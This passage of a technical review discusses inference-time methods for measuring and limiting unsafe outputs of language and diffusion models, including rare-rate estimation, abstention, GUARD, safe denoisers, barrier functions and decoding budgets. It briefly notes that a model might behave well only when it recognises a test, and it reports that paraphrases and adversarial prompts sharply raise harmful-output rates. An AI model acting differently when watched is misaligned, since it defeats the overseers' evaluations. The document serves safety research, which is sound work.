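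Liu and colleagues avoid a separate proposal by using the original model to generate many texts in parallel. Their method pauses at intervals to group the partial texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies texts in promising groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, suppose 100 partial texts each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem likely to end up harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 of the other texts, each with a weight of 0.0196. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that end up harmful. Poor grouping makes this estimate vary more, but on average it still equals the true rate.

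On the toxic-story prompt, the best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29·10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, compared with a reference rate of 1.24·10⁻⁵. But the standard deviation across runs was 2.0·10⁻⁵, larger than the rate itself, so a single run gave little information about the rate. The method was about as accurate as plain sampling with twice as many draws.

Sampling from the original model has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. With another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4·10⁻⁵ to 2.9·10⁻⁴, and reused the samples they already had. Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, whose proposals targeted the original threshold, gave estimates of only about 40% of the true rate. Estimates from the original model's own samples ranged from 1% too low to 14% too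 high. A provider that expects to revise its safety rules therefore has a reason to keep samples that don't depend on the current rule.

### Certifying a rate or abstaining

Chance-constrained inference uses sampling to decide whether to answer a request at all. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets a budget b for the rate of violations, such as false statements, among the answers that users receive. For each request, the system draws answers one at a time and has a verifier check them. After n answers, it compares the observed violation rate with the budget, allowing a margin of

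r_n = √( log(40·log₂(2n)) / (2n) )

at 95% confidence.

- If the observed rate plus r_n is at most b, the system certifies the request and returns the next answer it draws.
- If the observed rate minus r_n exceeds b, it abstains.
- If it reaches its sampling limit without a decision, it also abstains.

The margin is wider than for a test with a fixed number of draws because the system checks the result after every answer and could otherwise stop when the observed rate was misleading by chance. Mohandas states that if the answers are independent, the decision is correct with probability at least 95%, whenever the system stops. The margin is slightly too narrow to guarantee this for a system that could continue forever, because the observed rate of a fair coin eventually strays outside it, by a refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm. A cap on the number of draws makes this less of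 a concern.

The experiments used a budget of 0.4 and at most 40 answers per question from Llama-3.3-70B. The system certified all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no violations among the answers the system returned. However, the experiments can't have applied the printed formula exactly. The formula needs at least 17 draws to certify a question and at least seven to reject one, but the reported averages were 9.3 draws for easy questions and 6.1 for hard ones.

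A budget of 0.4 is far too high for safety, and small budgets require many draws. The number of draws grows as one over the square of the gap between the true rate and the budget. With b = 0.001, certifying a request takes about 3.4 million answers with no violations. If the provider fixes the number of draws in advance, the rule of three gives the same bound with 3,000 such answers.

The system also returns a fresh answer that the verifier hasn't examined. If the verifier is accurate, it would be safer to return an answer that has already passed, as rejection sampling does. The 95% also applies to each decision, not to the requests that pass. If every request is over the budget, the system answers only the few it certifies by mistake.

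### Inputs that users choose

An unsafe rate estimated on one distribution of requests is a poor guide to the rate on requests that someone chooses. Suppose one test prompt in a million belongs to a family that produces unsafe outputs half the time, and all other prompts are safe. The overall unsafe rate is then 5·10⁻⁷, but a user who discovers this family gets an unsafe output on about half of their attempts. The ratio bound from the previous section also applies to prompts. If no prompt is more than M times as common in new traffic as in the test, the new unsafe rate is at most M times the test rate. This limit doesn't apply to a user who can choose any prompt.

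Users can unintentionally change the rate of unsafe outputs by rewording a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Some paraphrases raised the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. The model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts, but answered one paraphrase of it harmfully 19% of the time.

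A provider that has estimated the harmful rate for many requests can forecast the worst one it will receive. If a fraction f of requests have a harmful rate above some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For f = 0.0001 and 10,000 requests, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the risk for 70% of their paraphrases from the other 30%, but they split the set at random, so both parts followed the same distribution.

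Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make similar forecasts and hope that past requests will often be representative of future ones. They note that searching directly for harmful prompts, by contrast, can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

A model might also behave well only when it recognizes a test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. But a broader distribution gives each dangerous input less probability, so the provider has to estimate smaller rates.

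## Inference-time methods that offer a safety guarantee

A measured unsafe rate holds only for requests like those the provider tested. Several inference-time methods come with a theorem instead, and their papers call them guaranteed, provably safe or almost surely safe. Some of these theorems cover every output, while others bound only an average or the distance from another model. Some hold only for an ideal version of the method that nobody can compute.

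### A trained proposal with a final check

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient autoregressive model can match the conditioned distribution in general. This result motivates their method, GUARD. In their proof, the base model generates a random instance of an NP-hard problem, such as a 3-SAT formula, followed by a random candidate solution. A rule accepts the text if the solution is correct. Both the model and the rule are easy to compute.

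Suppose an efficient left-to-right model had exactly the conditioned distribution. It would assign positive probability to a formula only if the formula is satisfiable, because every accepted text begins with a satisfiable formula. We could compute this probability by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities, and so decide 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of efficient sampler. The difficulty in this example comes from having to write the formula before its solution. If the base model chooses the clauses independently and uniformly, we can instead draw the assignment first and then choose each clause at random from the seven-eighths of all clauses that the assignment satisfies. Every assignment satisfies the same number of formulas, so this gives exactly the conditioned distribution. Rejection sampling would need about 2·10²⁴ draws for a formula with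 420 clauses.

GUARD trains a second language model, the proposal q, to approximate p_S by minimizing KL(p_S‖q), then samples from q until a text passes the checker. The paper's second theorem is the identity applied to checked samplers in the section on unsafe probability. It implies that when the divergence is low, few draws are needed and little fidelity is lost.

In one test, Gemma-2B, a small language model, had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". The base model did so in 0.23% of its texts and GUARD's proposal in 41.6%. In a second test, a version of GPT-2 had to continue a story with a negative opening so that a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positive sentiment. GUARD's proposal raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

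Training for the first test used 800,000 sampled texts. GUARD then takes about 2.4 draws per text, compared with 435 for ordinary rejection sampling. If we count only draws, including those used in training, GUARD's total is lower than rejection sampling's after about 1,850 texts.

Prompting the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were much less faithful to the conditioned distribution. The word usually came near the beginning of the text, whereas the conditioned distribution spreads it fairly evenly. On a measure of how many five-token phrases the texts share, the conditioned distribution scored 0.032, GUARD 0.040 and prompting 0.156. The best proposals came from starting with the prompted model and then training it, because the prompt supplied plenty of accepted texts from the start of training.

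GUARD guarantees that every output passes the checker but gives up a little fidelity. In the story test, every story's last sentence gets a high score, though a high score doesn't guarantee that the sentence is cheerful. Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against prompts designed to extract harmful content, but they didn't test this. A proposal trained on ordinary prompts might rarely produce a safe answer to such a prompt, and the provider would then have to refuse after a set number of draws.

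### Safe denoisers for images

A diffusion model generates an image by repeatedly estimating the average clean image behind a noisy one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, correct this estimate so that it averages only over safe images. (This is a different group from the one that developed GUARD.)

Let D be the base model's estimate for a particular noisy image, and let u be the probability that the clean image behind it is unsafe. Let D_S and D_U be the averages over the safe and unsafe possibilities. Then D = (1 − u)·D_S + u·D_U, and solving for D_S gives

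D_S = D + β*·(D − D_U), where β* = u/(1 − u).

The correction pushes the estimate away from the unsafe average, with a weight equal to the odds that the image is unsafe. Suppose the only clean values are 2, which is safe, and −2, which is unsafe, and the probability that the image is unsafe is u = 0.2. The base estimate is 1.2 and the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the corrected estimate is 1.2 + 0.25·(1.2 − (−2)) = 2, which is the safe value.

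With the exact weight at every noise level, the usual denoising process would sample from the conditioned distribution, apart from errors due to taking a finite number of steps, and so achieve both feasibility and fidelity. However, diffusion models are hard to condition because of 1 − u, the probability that the image will be safe once denoised. Computing it from the training data would mean comparing the noisy image with every safe training image at every step, and models such as Stable Diffusion were trained on billions of images.

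The practical method keeps a few hundred or a few thousand unsafe images. It estimates D_U as a weighted average of them, and replaces β* with

η · (average likelihood of the noisy image, given each stored unsafe image),

where η is a constant tuned by hand. The true weight also divides by the likelihood of the noisy image under the safe images, which varies from one noisy image to another, so no constant can replace it exactly. In a two-dimensional example, half the correct weight left some samples in the unsafe region, while double the correct weight also drove samples out of the safe region around it. A poorly chosen η therefore costs either safety or fidelity. The method also applies the correction only early in generation, since it degrades fine detail later.

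Kim and colleagues tested the safe denoiser on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 adversarial prompts for nudity and 515 stored unsafe images. An automatic detector classified 96.2% of the base model's images as unsafe, and 63.3% of those generated with the safe denoiser. SAFREE, which removes unsafe concepts from the prompt's internal representation, lowered the rate to 60.1% alone and 46.9% when combined with the safe denoiser. The safe denoiser increased the time per image from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds.

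In a simpler test, the exact weight would have excluded all female faces from the output of a model that generates portraits, but the approximation only reduced their share from 64.0% to 55.6%. It did better at excluding Chihuahuas from a model of ImageNet photographs. The share of images that a classifier recognized as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero, although image quality and variety also fell by standard measures.

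### Safe denoisers for text

Text diffusion models start with a row of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps, often many tokens at a time. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the same correction to these models, using stored unsafe texts instead of images.

The likelihood formula can't be used directly here because it gives zero weight to any stored text that disagrees with even one token written so far. After a few steps, no stored text would count. The method therefore gives mismatches a small positive weight and adjusts for the length of the text. These changes take it further from the exact identity, and the paper states that the method is "not a safety certificate".

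With prompts likely to produce toxic text, the share of unsafe continuations fell from 38.4% to 32.6% for one model and from 19.8% to 14.8% for another, LLaDA. The effect on deliberate attacks varied. For an instruction-trained version of LLaDA, one attack's success rate fell from 45.6% to 29.6%, but another's fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%.

On plain harmful requests, the same model's refusal rate fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the measured rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. We can't tell from these rates whether the answers that replaced refusals were useful. Yusuf, Jiang and Park caution that the automatic judges may be sensitive to writing style.

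*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) states that this implementation has no theoretical safety guarantee and proposes a revision called SADDER. SADDER uses the model's internal activations to find positions in the text that look risky, and corrects only those. The paper proves that the correction at a position is exact if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe. But the activations are only a proxy for these odds, so SADDER has no guarantee either.

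In the test with LLaDA, 38.6% of the continuations were unsafe without correction, 32.4% with the earlier method and 29.4% with SADDER. Drawing eight texts and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest lowered the unsafe rate to 19.0%, using eight times as much computation. These texts were also more fluent than SADDER's by a standard measure. With another model, UDLM, however, drawing several texts brought no improvement, whereas SADDER reduced the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%.

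The 19.0% is surprisingly high. If every prompt had an unsafe rate of 38.6%, all eight texts would be unsafe for only about one prompt in 2,000. So either some prompts nearly always produce unsafe text, or the reward model often selects an unsafe text when a safe one is available.

### Steering samples with barrier functions

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses them to steer a frozen diffusion or flow-matching model. The provider has to describe the safe set with a smooth function h, where h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is safe. For example, h could be a tolerance minus the squared difference between some pixels and their required colors.

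Generation starts from noise, which almost always violates the requirement. The method therefore adds an allowance ε to h, large enough at the start that h + ε is at least zero. The allowance then shrinks to zero by the last step. At every step, the algorithm looks at the random noise it has just drawn and adds the smallest push that ensures

(h + ε at the next step) ≥ (1 − ρ)·(h + ε now),

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h + ε is at least zero now, it is also at least zero at the next step, and so on to the end. There the allowance is gone, so h ≥ 0 and the output is safe. The argument holds for every sequence of random numbers, and the safe set can have any shape.

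The theorem assumes that a suitable push exists and that the algorithm finds it. Suppose the sample is at a peak of h where h is negative. Every small push then lowers h, so the sample has to jump to a safe point somewhere else. Finding such a point is the original feasibility problem, which can be NP-hard.

The practical algorithm also replaces h with a straight-line approximation at each step, so that a formula gives the push directly. This approximation can treat an unsafe point as safe. Let the safe set be a disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − ‖x‖², and let the sample be at its edge. A sideways step of 0.1 doesn't change the approximate value, but it takes the sample about 0.005 outside the disc. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated error. A provider can easily fix this by computing h for the finished output and discarding the output if h is negative.

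In the experiments, every final output met its constraint. One model planned movements for a robot arm that pushes a block, and the constraint limited how jerky the movements could be. Over 100 trials, the original model broke the limit an average of 14 times per trial, and a faster version broke it 19 times. With the barrier, there were no violations, the task score stayed at 0.92, and planning took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

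In an image test, the model had to generate bedrooms with a particular window in a fixed position. The pushes added about 13% to the running time. The rest of the image varied somewhat less than without the constraint, with a diversity score of about 6.6 compared with 7.35. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since fewer kinds of room suit a given window.

Gadginmath and colleagues also bound fidelity in terms of the size of the pushes, but the bound is incorrect. The proof treats each step as two normal distributions with different means, although the push depends on the noise and so changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose a single step adds standard normal noise to 0, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. The smallest push that ensures safety moves every negative result to 0, so half of all outputs are exactly 0. The base model produces exactly 0 with probability zero, so the KL divergence is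 infinite, but the stated bound is 0.25.

So the method moves unsafe outputs to the boundary of the safe set instead of redistributing their probability among the safe outputs. This is similar to the Wasserstein solution in the section on diffusion models. In a test with simulated physics, the final output was close to the boundary, using almost exactly the full error tolerance.

The method guarantees feasibility only for requirements that can be written as a function. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using neural-network classifiers as barriers for image content, but this failed several times. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images high safety scores, so the method did not intervene. The method was also no longer exact with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates a compressed code and then decodes it into an image, because decoding introduces errors.

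### Decoding with a safety budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims that InferenceGuard, a method of choosing tokens, produces safe responses almost surely, meaning with probability one. A cost model assigns a safety cost to each token in context, and a response counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining budget and uses it to choose the next token.

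With a budget of 10 and costs of 4, 5 and 3, the remaining budget falls to 6, 1 and then −2. The theory requires nonnegative costs, so a budget that falls below zero stays there, and the method can abandon the response as soon as that happens. If a later passage could have a cost of −5, the remaining budget would return to 3, and a polite ending could offset a harmful beginning. Checking the remaining budget at each step would then no longer be equivalent to checking the total.

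Ji and colleagues then make the penalty for overspending infinite. If a rule for choosing tokens overspends with positive probability, its average penalty is infinite. So if the best possible rule has a finite average penalty, it overspends with probability zero.

A finite average is possible only if some response to the prompt stays within the budget. The theorem also applies only to the best possible rule, and finding that rule can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, because a cost model can assign a high cost to every text that doesn't satisfy a formula.

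The theorem doesn't guarantee fidelity to the base model, because the quantity it optimizes includes no penalty for moving away from that model. The best rule could therefore give the same top-scoring safe response every time. In practice, InferenceGuard stays closer to the base model because it samples short blocks of text from that model and keeps the most promising ones. A small trained network uses the model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will stay within the budget.

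This search doesn't always succeed. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget. With the safety-trained Beaver-7B, 100% did. The test set has 3,400 prompts, and even if the researchers used all of them and saw no failures, the rule of three would only bound the failure rate at about 0.09%. A provider could recover the guarantee for every output by refusing whenever the finished response exceeds the budget, but the guarantee would still apply to the cost model's scores, not the actual harm.

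### Limiting the average cost

Other methods limit only the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It maximizes the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, while keeping the average cost below a limit. The solution is a tilted distribution with r − μ·c as its reward, where μ ≥ 0 sets how heavily harm is penalized.

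The method reduces the safety problem to finding one number, μ. Raising μ never raises the average cost, so the provider can find the right value by bisection, increasing μ if the average cost on a set of sample responses is too high and decreasing it otherwise. The provider then scores responses by r − μ·c, for example when choosing the best of N.

Chittepu and colleagues note that controlling the average cost can miss rare but severe failures. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the average is zero. The average also runs over prompts, so the method can meet the limit while answering one rare kind of request harmfully every time. If costs are never negative, limiting the average also limits the share of very costly outputs. For example, if the average is at most 0.1, no more than 1% of outputs can have a cost of 10 or higher.

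Even the limit on the average holds exactly only for the tilted distribution. Choosing the best of N responses only approximates sampling from that distribution, and choosing token by token is a rougher approximation, which Chittepu and colleagues call a heuristic. They prove that the estimated weight on the safety constraint is close to the right one if the provider uses enough prompts and sample responses, but the bound is very loose. With reward and harm scores between −1 and 1, safety weights up to 2, and a weight of 1 on the penalty for moving away from the base model, one of the bound's error terms falls below 0.1 only with about 670 billion responses per prompt. The actual error may be far smaller.

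In tests with best-of-N on two models of about three billion parameters, the calibrated penalty weight kept the average cost within the limit. With lower weights the average cost exceeded the limit, and higher weights reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with the calibrated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods, as scored by separate reward and cost models. A method that retrains the model with the same kind of constraint did better.

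When GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge, best-of-N performed about the same with no penalty on harm, the calibrated penalty, or a higher one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models). Alternatively, the calibrated penalty may have improved the scoring models' scores more than the responses themselves.

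### Staying close to a trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* (February 2026) needs no checker or cost model. It runs the base model alongside a trusted one, such as one that wasn't trained on the relevant copyrighted works, and limits how far the next-token probabilities can move from the trusted model's. Its more common version sets a KL budget for each token instead of the strict ratio limit described earlier. These budgets add up over a text, so 0.5 nats per token allows at most 5 nats over ten tokens.

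The distribution within the budget that is closest to the base model in KL divergence is proportional to a power of the base model's probabilities times a power of the trusted model's, with exponents that add up to one. When the two models agree closely enough, the base model is already within the budget and is left unchanged.

Suppose the base model has memorized a ten-token passage and gives each token a probability of 0.98 when the preceding ones are in place, while the trusted model gives each one 0.02. A budget of 0.5 nats per token allows each token a probability of about 0.27, so the chance of reproducing the whole passage falls from 82% to about two in a million.

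The budget for the whole text is a much weaker guarantee than the budget for each token. If a method could distribute the 5 nats in any way over the ten tokens, it could reproduce the passage about 14% of the time. So a provider who wants to prevent copying has to check both the total budget and how the method distributes it.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted model is on the same prompt. The output is less faithful to the base model wherever the two models' predictions differ, including on harmless facts that only the base model has learned. The service has to run both models for every token.

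### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares the methods as their theorems describe them, except for safe denoisers, where it describes the approximation that people can actually run.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption | Extra work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | Every output | An exact checker | Training a proposal, then a few draws per output | Some fidelity |
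| Barrier functions | Every output | A known function for the safe set, and a suitable push at every step | 13% to 34% more time in tests | Fidelity near the boundary |
| InferenceGuard | Every output | Nonnegative costs and the best possible rule for choosing tokens | A search guided by a trained network | Fidelity |
| Lagrangian Reward Augmentation | Average cost | Exact samples from the tilted distribution | Calibration, then several draws per output | Safety of individual outputs |
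| Anchored Decoding | Divergence from a trusted model | A trusted model that is safe on the same prompt | Running a second model | Fidelity where the models disagree |
| Safe denoisers | Nothing | None | Under 1% more time for images | Some safety and some fidelity |

These methods allow very different numbers of unsafe answers in a million. A guarantee for every output allows none if the checker is exact. If unsafe answers score 1 and safe ones score 0, limiting the average score to 0.01 allows 10,000 unsafe answers, which could all come from the same few prompts. Limiting the total divergence from a trusted model to 0.01 nats allows about 1,600 if the trusted model is unsafe once in a million answers. Safe denoisers set no limit, so the provider can only measure the rate.

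Methods with weak guarantees can reduce the computation needed for a strong one. On the adversarial nudity prompts, Stable Diffusion produced a safe image 3.8% of the time. If this rate were the same for every prompt, rejection sampling with an exact checker would need about 26 images and 84 seconds on average to find a safe one. Adding SAFREE and the safe denoiser would reduce this to about two images and eight seconds, but the accepted images would follow the modified sampler's probabilities instead of the base model's.
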